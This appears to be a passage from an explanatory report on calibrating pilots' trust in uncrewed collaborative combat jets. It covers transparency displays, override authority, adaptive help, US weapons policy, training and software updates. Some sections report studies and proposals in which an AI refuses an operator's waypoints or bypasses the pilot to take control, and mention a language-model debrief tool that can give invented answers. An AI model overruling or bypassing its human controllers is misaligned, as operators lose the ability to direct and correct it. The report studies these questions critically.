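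With raw data, the pilot can see that B's readings have stopped, especially if each reading is timestamped. But the pilot then has to work out what may have changed. In 90 seconds, a truck driving at 10 metres per second could have moved 900 metres, and B itself could be more than 22 kilometres from its last known position. The pilot also has to remember which orders B received before the link failed.

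Designers can reduce these problems by lowering the score as evidence ages and by giving orders an expiry time. When an order expires, the jet stops the task and returns to an agreed point. Once the link is restored, the jet could report changes first, for example that the radar has stopped transmitting and is moving north. It should also receive the pilot's new orders before it resumes the old ones. These remedies follow from the example, not from experiments.

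### Three levels of transparency

The jet's picture of the situation includes its own plans as well as the radar. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what a machine should show the people working with it. They based it on Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which are perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) sets out the three corresponding levels of transparency. The table applies them to a jet looking for the radar.

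| Level | What the interface shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's current state, goals and plan | Searching the northern area; turning west |
| 2 | Its reasons, including limits set by the surroundings | Turning because a ridge blocks the signal |
| 3 | Its predictions and their uncertainty | Position within 500 metres in two minutes, 70 per cent likely |

At Level 1, the pilot learns that the jet is turning. At Level 2, the pilot can object that the ridge is somewhere else, which would reveal an error in the jet's map. At Level 3, the pilot also has a prediction to check, because a jet that still has no position after five minutes is doing worse than predicted. But each level adds more to read, and the pilot may have very little time.

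Boyce and colleagues tested the model with 45 college students, who watched a simulated ground vehicle that accompanied a squad of soldiers. One group saw only the vehicle's current status. Another also saw the areas that helped or hindered the vehicle, which explained its choices. The third group saw all of this plus predictions and uncertainty. During the task, the students answered questions about what the vehicle was doing, and the researchers measured their trust and workload.

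The researchers expected understanding, trust and workload to rise with transparency, but the groups did not differ significantly in workload or in how well they answered the questions. Trust rose only in the group that saw status and reasons without predictions. Boyce and colleagues nevertheless concluded that such displays could improve soldiers' trust and situation awareness. Their results support only the conclusion about trust, and only for one of the displays.

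Each group had about 15 people, so a comparison of two groups would miss a moderate difference about three times in four, and the experiment can't show that transparency is useless. The students also had no recommendations to accept or reject, so it can't show whether more trust in the vehicle would make them better or worse at relying on it.

Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested how a software agent's transparency affects people's reliance on it. Thirty people used a simulator to direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and the agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because it had not taken into account outside information, such as the commander's intent. As transparency increased, participants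 chose the right plan more often and trusted the agent more, but their workload and response time did not increase.

This is the better evidence for transparency, because participants had to tell good plans from bad ones and got better at it. But they could find the errors by comparing the plan with information they already had. A pilot whose jet has a failing receiver may have nothing to check the plan against. An explanation generated from bad data can also be clear and convincing, so transparency may make that kind of error harder to detect.

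More explanation doesn't always help. Julia Wright and colleagues had sixty people guide a simulated convoy with an agent that suggested route changes. People accepted fewer bad suggestions when the agent gave a reason, but the number rose again when it also showed how old its information was. The age of a report should have been useful, but its meaning was ambiguous, and participants may have stopped trying to interpret it. Pilots would therefore need to test a fighter display with the exact information it will show, while also flying and fighting.

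### Orders that leave the details to the machine

"Find the radar in this area" is a task-level order. The pilot sets the goal, and the jet makes dozens of smaller decisions about route, altitude and sensors.

The pilot's order has to include limits as well as a goal. A jet that receives only "find the radar" might fly within missile range to get a better measurement, or switch on its own radar and warn the enemy. The pilot could also tell it to stay at least 30 kilometres away and not transmit. Every limit takes time to enter, so designers would probably store the usual ones in advance. A pilot in a hurry may then forget which limits are in force.

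*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020), an analysis of small-drone missions, lists several ways a person can intervene after giving a drone an order. The person can give the drone new information, confirm or reject a sighting, command it directly (for example, to return home), or change what it is permitted to do. Changing a permission is useful for a busy pilot because it applies to many later decisions. For example, the pilot might let an uncrewed jet use its radar for the next two minutes without approving each transmission.

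Task-level orders save the most effort when the pilot doesn't watch the jet carry them out, but a pilot who watches less may know too little to take over, as the Munich experiment suggested. The pace of combat may make this worse. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military AI, argues that commanders of collaborative combat aircraft may face growing mental demands as the aircraft become more numerous and sophisticated, and that people may come to see the human as the bottleneck. Air forces would then be tempted to reduce the pilot's part in decisions, even though the pilot may be slow because they are checking something important.

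### Who may overrule whom

In many test aircraft, the human has final authority. During the flights that Wang and colleagues analysed, the safety pilot could disengage the autonomous autopilot and fly with stick and rudder. This arrangement depends on having a pilot aboard at the controls. A crew supervising an unmanned aircraft over a data link can override it only if their command reaches the aircraft.

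Researchers at Georgia Tech studied the opposite possibility, an AI that can overrule the human. *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 27 participants in an immersive flight simulator. Each participant was an intelligence analyst aboard a surveillance aircraft that an AI was flying off the coast of San Diego. The analyst and the AI had to find enemy ships hidden among fishing and cargo vessels. The aircraft had to approach each ship to classify it, first with a long-range camera and then more closely, without entering the range of an enemy ship's weapons.

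The AI flew a search pattern, and the analyst could add waypoints. The experiment compared four versions of the AI, each at two levels of task load, so every participant completed eight missions.

| Mode | What the AI did | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | Always flew to the analyst's waypoints | Neutral; participants wanted to change the search pattern |
| Collaborative | Accepted or refused waypoints without giving a reason | Negative |
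| Collision avoidance | Suggested ways around enemy weapons, and avoided them unprompted if the analyst did nothing | Clear favourite |
| Search optimisation | Suggested better search patterns on request | Neutral; participants wanted the patterns to avoid enemy weapons |

Participants disliked the lack of explanation in the collaborative mode. In the collision avoidance mode, they appreciated keeping full authority over navigation while getting help with threats, and said this let them concentrate on longer-term planning. But the AI in the collision avoidance mode also altered the aircraft's path. It combined the analyst's waypoints with its own threat avoidance, and acted by itself when the analyst gave no input. Participants may have accepted this because its purpose was obvious and they shared it.

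The collaborative AI could refuse, gave no reasons and left the analyst responsible for avoiding enemy weapons, so the comparison does not establish what made refusal unpopular. An AI that refused a waypoint and explained that the waypoint led into missile range might have been much more popular. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to compare refusals with and without reasons while keeping the rest of the AI's behaviour the same.

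Agbeyibor and colleagues reported questionnaire and interview results, but no figures showing that people performed better in their favourite mode. They acknowledged that their participants' backgrounds were unevenly mixed, that the design limited comparisons between modes, and that future work needed higher task loads and a fuller measure of trust. Background seems to have mattered, because participants without AI experience tended to be less satisfied with the AI and said they had expected more from it.

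Since 2014, US F-16s have carried an automatic system that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It acts only at almost the last moment, so it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying, and the pilot can override it. It has saved several pilots who had lost consciousness or become disoriented. In these emergencies the danger is unambiguous and there is only one sensible response, which is rarely true when searching for a radar. An AI that refused to send a jet towards a suspected missile site might protect the jet but harm the mission.

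### Help that increases with workload

Designers fix all of these arrangements before take-off, but a pilot's spare capacity changes from minute to minute. If the AI always gave as much help as the pilot needed at the busiest moment, the pilot would have little to do at other times and might lose track of what was going on. Adaptive help is an attempt to avoid this by letting the machine take on more work when its measurements suggest the pilot is overloaded, and less afterwards.

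Estimating workload during a task is feasible in simulators. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combined physiological and behavioural data to classify the workload of operators on a simulated surveillance task, then designed assistance that depended on the result. In 2007 Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell used physiological signals to trigger help for people directing simulated drones. Participants performed better with this help, and improved more when the trigger was set for the individual rather than for the group. These results are evidence that the idea can work in a laboratory, but they do not show that the measurements would remain reliable in a fighter, where the pilot wears a helmet and experiences hard turns and fear.

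*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea in a setting closer to a fighter. Participants flew a simulated Rafale on a strike mission that involved refuelling, missile defences and a drone whose data they had to use. They flew with no help, with an autopilot they could switch on, or with an AI that suggested taking over the aircraft's heading and altitude, which they could refuse.

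| Help available | Performance | Missed strikes | Workload (NASA-TLX, of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.37% | 33.33% | 14.37 |
| Autopilot | 81.25% | 12.5% | 13.37 |
| AI that suggests taking over | 88.75% | 8.3% | 12.62 |

Paul and colleagues interpret this as support for dynamic sharing of control. But it was a pilot study, and the averages are consistent with eight flights per condition, for example four people each flying every condition twice. With three targets per flight, the missed strikes would be 8, 3 and 2 out of 24, so the AI would have missed just one fewer than the ordinary autopilot.

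Practice may also explain some of the improvement. The mission stayed essentially the same, and the sessions are listed in the order no help, autopilot, AI, with that sequence repeated once. If participants flew them in that order, they had more practice by the time they flew with the AI in each round. The researchers recorded heart rate and brain activity only to study how the pilots responded to each kind of help, so the experiment provides no evidence about help triggered by measured workload.

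Sensing errors are a serious problem for such a trigger. Suppose a pilot is overloaded for 10 minutes of a 100-minute mission. A detector that correctly detects 80 per cent of overloaded minutes, and wrongly reports overload in 10 per cent of the others, would trigger help in 8 of the overloaded minutes and 9 of the others, so more than half of the help would be unnecessary. The pilot would also get no help in 2 overloaded minutes, perhaps after coming to expect it.

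A change in the machine's role can surprise the pilot. Suppose the AI takes over the search for the radar because the pilot is busy with an incoming missile. Once the missile has passed, the pilot may send a jet to an area that the AI has already searched, or assume that the AI is still watching an area it has handed back. The pilot has to notice the change and remember the new division of work when they have the least capacity to do so. Help can also switch on and off repeatedly. It lowers the pilot's workload, the machine measures the drop and withdraws the help, and the workload rises again. A delay before withdrawing help would reduce this switching but leave the machine in charge for longer.

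*Neuro-Secure Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (Samso Pericon, 2026) proposes a more limited version, which nobody has tested as a whole. The system would estimate workload from brain signals, gaze and behaviour, and use the estimate to simplify displays or recommend moving a task to the machine. It would not change who has authority. If the signals conflicted or looked unreliable, the system would stop adapting, and it would return control only after the pilot confirmed the change. The paper also argues that brain sensing should stay out of operational aircraft unless it performs measurably better than simpler methods based on gaze or behaviour.

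Paul and colleagues write that in future their system may let the AI bypass the pilot and take direct control in critical situations with too little time for a human decision. They did not test this. Such an AI would have to recognise a much wider range of emergencies than the F-16's ground-avoidance system does, and also judge correctly that the pilot could not deal with them.

### Human judgement over weapons

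US policy does not require a person to approve every weapon release. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. According to the Department of War's summary of the revision, designers must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Systems must also perform reliably under realistic conditions, and their users must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

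The directive allows autonomous weapons, subject to a review process. Its 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined one as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Under that version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft must not select and attack new targets by itself when communications fail, although it may continue against targets that a person has already selected. In the example of the broken link, the jet could therefore still attack the radar after the pilot had tried to cancel.

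Air Force officials have described a stricter arrangement for collaborative combat aircraft, in which only a human can decide to release a weapon. A Pentagon official also told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. These statements describe practice, but the directive's standard is looser, because "appropriate" could in some cases mean judgement exercised when a commander launches a weapon, well before the weapon selects a target.

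NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and contemplates completely autonomous systems. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, having AI initiate actions would move people from approving them towards vetoing them.

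On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system could meet that definition without anyone approving its actions in advance. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid rewrite could weaken testing or human judgement. He noted that the existing procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits and allow people to stop their use.

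The update was due on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued it, so the 2023 version remains the safest guide to what the policy requires. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Congress may define the requirement more closely. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill under which people must be able to supervise such systems, intervene or stop them, and take manual control if something fails. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the systems would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. NOTUS reported that the draft does not detail what human judgement would look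 like. The draft lists what a system must make possible but doesn't specify how much of it a pilot has to do.

The monitoring data would matter most in a case like the faulty receiver. A pilot who authorises an attack after seeing only a score of 96 per cent has made the decision without a chance to judge the evidence. Existing policy doesn't say whether that is an appropriate level of judgement. If it becomes law, the Senate's wording would give designers a reason to show that two of the three jets disagreed. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that the defence bill was still unsettled in early December 2026.

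## Can displays, training and experience keep trust calibrated?

A new display or training course improves calibration if crews then rely on the AI more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Neither higher trust nor better overall performance is enough to show this. Trust also rises when crews become more willing to accept every recommendation. The invented figures below compare an ordinary display with two alternatives for a crew that receives 100 recommendations, 80 of them right.

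| Display | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Acceptance rate | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | 10 | 70% | 30 |
| X | 76 | 16 | 92% | 20 |
| Y | 72 | 5 | 77% | 13 |

Only display Y improves calibration. With display X, the crew makes a third fewer errors than with the ordinary display, but only because it accepts more recommendations and the AI is usually right. It also accepts 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations, up from 50 per cent. Display X would still look like a success in a report on trust and performance. If jamming left the AI right half the time and the crew kept the same habits, the crew would make about 43 errors with display X, 38 with the ordinary display and 18 with display Y.

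### Guiding the pilot's attention

In January 2026 Smith and Schnell published the test that comes closest so far to conditions in a fighter cockpit. Pilots worked on combat tasks other than flying while an AI appeared to fly their aircraft through live combat manoeuvres. They worked with and without an "attention calibration system", which was meant to help them divide their attention between watching the AI and their other tasks. With the system, they performed their tasks better, their trust rose and their workload fell.

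These results fit display X as well as display Y. The reported results compare flying with the system to flying without it. To show that the system improves calibration, the researchers would also have to compare an AI that flies well with one that flies badly, and find that the system made pilots more ready to step in when the AI flew badly. The AI's control was only simulated, so the researchers would have had to stage any bad flying.

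Guidance of this kind also gives the pilot something else to rely on. Suppose a pilot without it notices 60 per cent of the AI's dangerous manoeuvres. With it, the pilot notices 95 per cent of the manoeuvres the system flags but only 20 per cent of the others, having stopped looking for them. If the system flags a fraction f of the dangerous manoeuvres, the pilot notices

0.95f + 0.2(1 − f)

of them. That comes to 88 per cent when f is 0.9. When f is 0.5 it is 57.5 per cent, slightly worse than having no guidance. Even then, the pilot would probably feel less busy and do better at the other tasks, so workload and task scores wouldn't reveal the problem.

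### A confidence display for pilots in icing

The best evidence that a display can improve calibration comes from civil flying. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes a simulator experiment in which 30 instructor pilots used a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Ice on the tail can require nearly the opposite control inputs from ice on the wing, so following wrong advice can make a stall worse. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other fifteen saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Each pilot flew 28 approaches.

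Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which is close to what the test requires.

A simple calculation shows why knowing the overall reliability is not much help. Suppose an aid is right 95 per cent of the time in half of all cases and 45 per cent of the time in the other half, while a pilot working alone is right 60 per cent of the time. The aid's overall reliability is 70 per cent, so a pilot who knows only that figure should always follow it. A pilot who can see which kind of case this is should follow the aid in the good half and ignore it in the other:

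0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5 per cent

The gain depends on the confidence figure being accurate. If the display showed high confidence in every case, the pilot's accuracy would return to 70 per cent. If it showed high confidence in the bad half and low confidence in the good half, the pilot would be right only 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 60 = 52.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than working alone. Neural networks can assign very high confidence to inputs unlike anything in their training data, and an enemy has a strong incentive to produce such inputs.

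*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* measured the harm from wrong information in another icing experiment, in which 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which shows what is wrong, and nine had a command display, which shows what to do about it. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, particularly with the command display. A pilot who knows only what to do has little to check the instruction against. For a fighter display, this favours showing "receiver C disagrees" over "do not attack".

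### TrustMATE and the calibration loop

The TrustMATE project applied these ideas to a pilot whose own aircraft an AI is flying in a dogfight. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, described its designs for the company SoarTech. The system runs a continuous loop:

1. It estimates the pilot's trust from heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements, and from behaviour such as taking control.
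2. It estimates the AI's trustworthiness, using a separate assessor that looks at how the AI performed in similar situations before.
3. It compares the two estimates and changes the display to raise or lower the pilot's trust.

The loop can do harm if either estimate is wrong. In the next table, the pilot estimates that the AI has an 80 per cent chance of coping with the situation, but the true chance is 50 per cent.

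| | Pilot's trust | AI's trustworthiness | Cue to the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates | 80% | 50% | Trust the AI less |
| Trust estimated too low | 40% | 50% | Trust the AI more |
| Trustworthiness estimated too high | 80% | 90% | Trust the AI more |

In a fighter, the system could easily misjudge both the pilot's trust and the AI's reliability. A hard turn raises the pilot's heart rate, which the system could misread as distrust. An assessor that works from past performance has the least data in unfamiliar situations, where the AI is also most likely to fail. The system would then encourage the pilot to trust the AI when it should give a warning.

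TrustMATE's designers interviewed pilots and tried three cues in a virtual-reality headset. The first showed whether the AI classed the fight as offensive, neutral or defensive, and which way it was going. The second showed the assessor's estimate of the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The third warned of the direction and strength of the AI's next manoeuvre, with a spoken alert before very hard turns.

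Pilots found the offensive-defensive indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute, and Taylor thought it would have to be reliable to be useful. The manoeuvre warning did not fully work during the evaluation. These early opinions about the cues don't show whether pilots took over at better moments.

Even an accurate display of the AI's chance of winning could mislead the pilot, because a low figure may mean that the AI is flying badly or that the opponent started with a large advantage. If the display shows 40 per cent, the pilot should take over if they would have a 60 per cent chance flying by hand, but not if they would have a 20 per cent chance. The pilot therefore needs a comparison of the AI's chance with their own from the same position, which would be even harder to compute than the AI's chance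 alone.

The project's designers also had to slow the display to a rate that people could follow, because the AI reassessed the fight several times a second. Different AIs did not provide equivalent data, so a cue that worked with one company's software might be unavailable or mean something slightly different with another's. That would be awkward for aircraft designed to run software from six suppliers.

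### Showing a cue only when it is needed

Some experimental evidence supports the pilots who wanted the indicator only when on the defensive. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) studied 116 online volunteers who inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each of up to 30 checkpoints, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was 90 per cent reliable in good weather and 50 per cent in bad weather. The researchers designed the pictures so that people would be right more than 75 per cent of the time.

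A reliability indicator stayed on the screen throughout. Some participants also received a cue if they chose automatic inspection in bad weather and had done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

Participants who received no cue kept using the automatic inspection in bad weather, although the indicator showed that its reliability had dropped. The cues changed what participants chose. The experiment directly tested one half of calibration, whether people rely on the AI less when its reliability falls. One of the groups with cues was also significantly better at telling signals from noise (sensitivity) than the group without. Taylor summarised the experiment as showing that any kind of cue improved calibration,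 which is somewhat stronger than the sensitivity result.

The software could time the cue correctly because the experimenters had set the drone's reliability. In combat, the system would have to estimate both the AI's reliability and the pilot's skill. The experiment also tested only over-reliance. A cue that always discourages use of the AI could pass such a test while making people reject good advice. Researchers would therefore also have to count how often people stopped using the AI when it was working.

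Newer methods also try to limit how often the cue appears. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) notes that continually monitoring such information can add to workload. It describes the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, software that determines whether to show the cue by comparing how likely a person is to rely on the machine with the cue and without it.

### Explanations and handoffs

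Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, found that information about the automation can take up more attention than it frees. Twenty-four US Army aviators each completed four laboratory sessions, doing several tasks at once. Software estimated their workload and either offered automation, letting the aviator choose when to hand over a task, or forced the handover. The researchers separately varied whether a display explained what the automation was doing and why, showing it in half of the sessions.

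The explanations raised workload, and aviators understood and predicted the situation better without them. The explanations had no statistically significant effect on trust (p = 0.098). Trust depended more on who controlled the handover. When aviators chose the handover themselves, they understood the situation better across transitions and spent less time watching tasks the automation was handling. Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handovers, with explanations only on demand or in selected phases of flight.

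They say the voluntary handovers made reliance better calibrated, but watching an automated task less is an improvement only while the automation works. A pilot with the same habit would take longer to notice a fault.

The result on explanations seems to conflict with the icing experiment, in which more information helped. The difference may be whether pilots could act on the information. An icing pilot could use the confidence figure immediately to decide whether to follow the advice. An aviator handling several tasks may have had no decision that depended on the automation's reasons, so reading them took attention without helping. If so, a cockpit should show information about the AI only where it could change what the pilot does next. No experiment with pilots has compared the two kinds of display, so this explanation is still a guess.

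### Training aircrew to check

A 45-minute training session in France improved how well aircrew checked proposals attributed to uncrewed aircraft. *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of forty military aircrew with an average age of 24. They flew a low-level route for 15 minutes in a virtual-reality cockpit. Every 90 seconds, a display showed a target and a landmark with a statement about where one lay relative to the other. Half of the statements were wrong, and participants had 10 seconds to decide whether each was correct.

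After the first flight, 18 participants practised the same judgement 160 times on an ordinary computer, without having to fly. After each answer, the screen showed them whether they had been right and displayed a compass to make the geometry clearer. The other 22 did no training. Everyone flew again 24 hours later.

| Measure | Trained: before | Trained: after | Untrained: before | Untrained: after |
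|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 48% | 25% | 51% | 43% |
| Average response time | 7.5 s | 6.0 s | 7.9 s | 7.1 s |
| Workload rating | 14.0 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 13.2 |

Before training, both groups made about as many errors as they would have by guessing. The trained group then improved significantly more in accuracy and speed. Workload ratings fell by similar amounts in both groups, probably because everyone had grown used to the simulator.

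In the checking rule's terms, training lowered c, the burden of a check, and raised d, the share of errors a check catches. That makes checking worthwhile in more situations, even if the pilot's trust stays the same. Improving checks in this way may be a more dependable aim for training than changing trust, because a pilot who can check a proposal in six seconds doesn't have to predict whether it is right.

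The study did not measure trust, and its published error rate combines wrong proposals accepted with right proposals rejected. Half of the proposals were wrong, so an error rate of 25 per cent could mean that participants accepted half of the wrong proposals and rejected none of the right ones, which would be serious over-reliance. It could also mean that they rejected half of the right proposals and accepted none of the wrong ones. Because the study included both kinds of proposal, the researchers should be able to calculate each rate from their data.

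The training also prepared people for an AI that is wrong half the time, which no air force would accept. In other searches, such as luggage screening, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Aircrew who find a wrong proposal every 20 seconds in training may therefore miss one that appears only once in a week of flying. Retesting the participants several weeks after training, with 2 per cent of proposals wrong, would show how much of the gain lasts in more realistic conditions.

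### Reading about an AI or practising with it

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of getting to know an AI before a mission. The participants were 60 university students and staff who played video games, not aircrew. Each flew one aircraft in a simple surveillance game while a rule-based AI flew another. Identifying a hostile target's weapons meant flying within their range, and the AI's aircraft was the better choice for this because it could withstand more damage.

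Twenty people read a six-page document about the AI, including its decision rules, strengths and weaknesses. Another twenty had a practice round with the AI, and the remaining twenty learned only how to command it. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes.

People who had read the document or practised were more likely to send the AI to identify weapons, the task it suited. Those who had only learned the commands began to do the same in later rounds. Average scores hardly differed, at 1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for those who practised and 1,275 for the rest.

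The readers tended to choose a cautious plan in which the AI took all the risk. This protected their own aircraft but left too little time for the AI to identify every weapon, so they missed the bonus for finishing early. People who had practised were more willing to let the AI choose its own priorities, having tried this mode when nothing was at stake. Some of the readers avoided it because they did not understand it and did not want to experiment during a scored round.

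Participants also found the AI's rules difficult to learn. The AI favoured one quarter of the map only if it held at least seven more unidentified targets than the next. Only 45 per cent of the readers correctly answered a quiz question about what it would do with a difference of six. Most participants found the formulas behind its priorities too complex to use during the game. Among the people who had read or practised, those with experience of AI did worse on the quiz than those without, perhaps because they expected the AI to work like systems they already knew.

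Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and free experimentation. For a fighter squadron, the practice would have to include failures. The AI in the game followed the same rules throughout, so participants learned what it was good at but never had to recognise that its performance had deteriorated.

### Debriefing an uncrewed aircraft

Fighter pilots traditionally learn most about each other's decisions in the debrief, when they go through a mission and ask why each person did what they did. An uncrewed jet can't take part, so Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre run by MIT, has built a tool called ARCADE that analyses the mission plan and flight data. Pilots can question it as they would question a human pilot. The laboratory built ARCADE for the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base, which is working out how to use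 CCA, and has delivered a prototype for the unit to test.

Reviewing the jet's tracks in a debrief could give pilots the kind of feedback that participants in Scielzo and Lin's simulator received after every decision. Pilots could work out from the raw data why the jet acted as it did, but a debrief may raise dozens of questions. A former fighter pilot on the ARCADE team expects the tool to save a lot of time.

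But ARCADE uses a language model, so its answers come from a second AI with its own faults. Lincoln Laboratory acknowledges that invented answers and bias are a challenge, made worse because commercial language models don't know fighter pilots' vocabulary. If the jet turned away from a target because of a sensor fault, but the tool said it was avoiding a missile site, the pilot could leave the debrief with more trust in the jet and a wrong idea of how it works. The unit could test for this by planting known faults in recorded missions and comparing how often they are identified by pilots using the tool and by pilots using only the raw data.

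### A system that earned trust in the air

The automatic ground collision avoidance system in the F-16 is the best example of fighter pilots coming to trust a machine that can take control from them. By 2023 it had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023). The system contains no machine learning, and it followed more than three decades of research.

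Its designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because an unnecessary pull-up could spoil an attack or endanger the aircraft, and pilots who experienced several might switch the system off and lose its protection. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment before pulling up. Its recovery is always the same, so a pilot can learn it in a minute and recognise it immediately.

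Pilots could also see whether the system had been right, because the flight data from a recovery show where the ground was and how close the aircraft came to it. An uncrewed jet's tracks can be much harder to verify.

Even this trust may be fragile. In one study that Hobbs and Li cite, a pilot thought pilots would probably turn the system off after a single mistake. If the mistake were a harmless pull-up, turning the system off would be a clear case of under-reliance, since avoiding a nuisance would mean giving up protection with a long record of saving lives.

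### Two hundred hours in an optionally piloted aircraft

Wang and colleagues described how trust in the software changed on a two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed recordings from flights between 2021 and 2023 and estimated how much they had trusted the software at each moment, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also estimated the minimum trust they had needed to leave the software in control.

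In cruise, the software always gave a smoother ride and held its path more precisely than the test pilot, and the crew's trust in it grew slowly. They were still not relaxed about landing, where the threshold for trust was highest, or about take-off, when the pilot kept a hand over the switch that disengaged the software. A sudden nose-down movement just after take-off reduced trust even when it was safe.

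The crew did not treat good flying in cruise as proof that the software could land, which is encouraging for calibration. Some of their reactions had little to do with reliability, however, and they apparently cared about being in control as well as being safe. Pilots sometimes took over on the ground because the software taxied too slowly for them. In flights in which the aircraft was deliberately shaken to measure its stability, they accepted larger movements when flying by hand than when the software was flying, although they knew the software had finer control.

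The crew reconstructed these trust levels afterwards, partly from signs such as their own posture and when they had disengaged the software. Wang and colleagues interpreted each disengagement as the moment when trust fell below the threshold. Because the disengagements helped to produce the trust curves, the curves can't be independent evidence of why the pilots disengaged. Five people whose job was to test the software are also a poor guide to how a squadron would trust the finished product.

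### Does trust survive a software update?

None of this evidence shows whether pilots' trust in one version of an AI is appropriate for the next. The ground collision system makes the same manoeuvre every time, so past recoveries are good evidence about future ones. An AI that learned to fight by trial and error is harder to predict from its past behaviour. In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022), Javorsek, who ran ACE before directing operational tests of the F-35, classed traditional rule-based autopilots as very predictable, and AI trained entirely by deep reinforcement learning as hardly explainable and likely to do novel things. A novel move may be brilliant or a mistake, and a pilot who has never seen it can't easily tell which.

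How much old experience is worth after an update depends on what changed. Suppose the previous version identified 95 per cent of aircraft correctly through cloud, and the pilot sees a 10 per cent chance that the update has reduced this to 60 per cent. Five correct tracks in a row have a probability of 0.95⁵ = 0.77 if the update did no damage and 0.6⁵ = 0.08 if it did. After seeing them, the pilot should put the chance of damage at

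0.1 × 0.08 / (0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.77) = 0.01

A few good tracks through cloud are enough to restore most of the pilot's confidence, but five in clear air would not help if the update had left performance there unchanged. Pilots therefore need to know which functions an update affects and to test those functions before relying on them.

If the first track after the update is wrong, the chance of damage rises from 10 to 47 per cent. A pilot who becomes wary after one mistake is sensible in this case, but would be overreacting if the software had not changed for months. A warning on the display that a function is new could help pilots tell these situations apart.

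Javorsek favours introducing automation one feature at a time, as carmakers do. A project called Death Claw automated only the last part of aiming an aircraft's gun, and the pilots who tested it in a modified F-16 in 2017 were all positive about it. With a narrow feature, the pilot can see whether it worked and knows what to stop using if it didn't. Gradual release could still mislead pilots, who might trust difficult features because easy ones worked. Squadrons could look for this by recording how much pilots rely on each function.

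### Flying together

Many military pilots say that trust in an uncrewed wingman has to come from flying with it. In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, Lt. Cmdr. Mark Jbeily, a US Navy fighter instructor, compared this to trust between human pilots. He said that wings show a pilot has completed known training and will behave predictably, and that other pilots can ask in a debrief why the pilot did something. He wants at least some live flights with CCA, just as Navy pilots fire real missiles on test ranges before they have to do so in combat.

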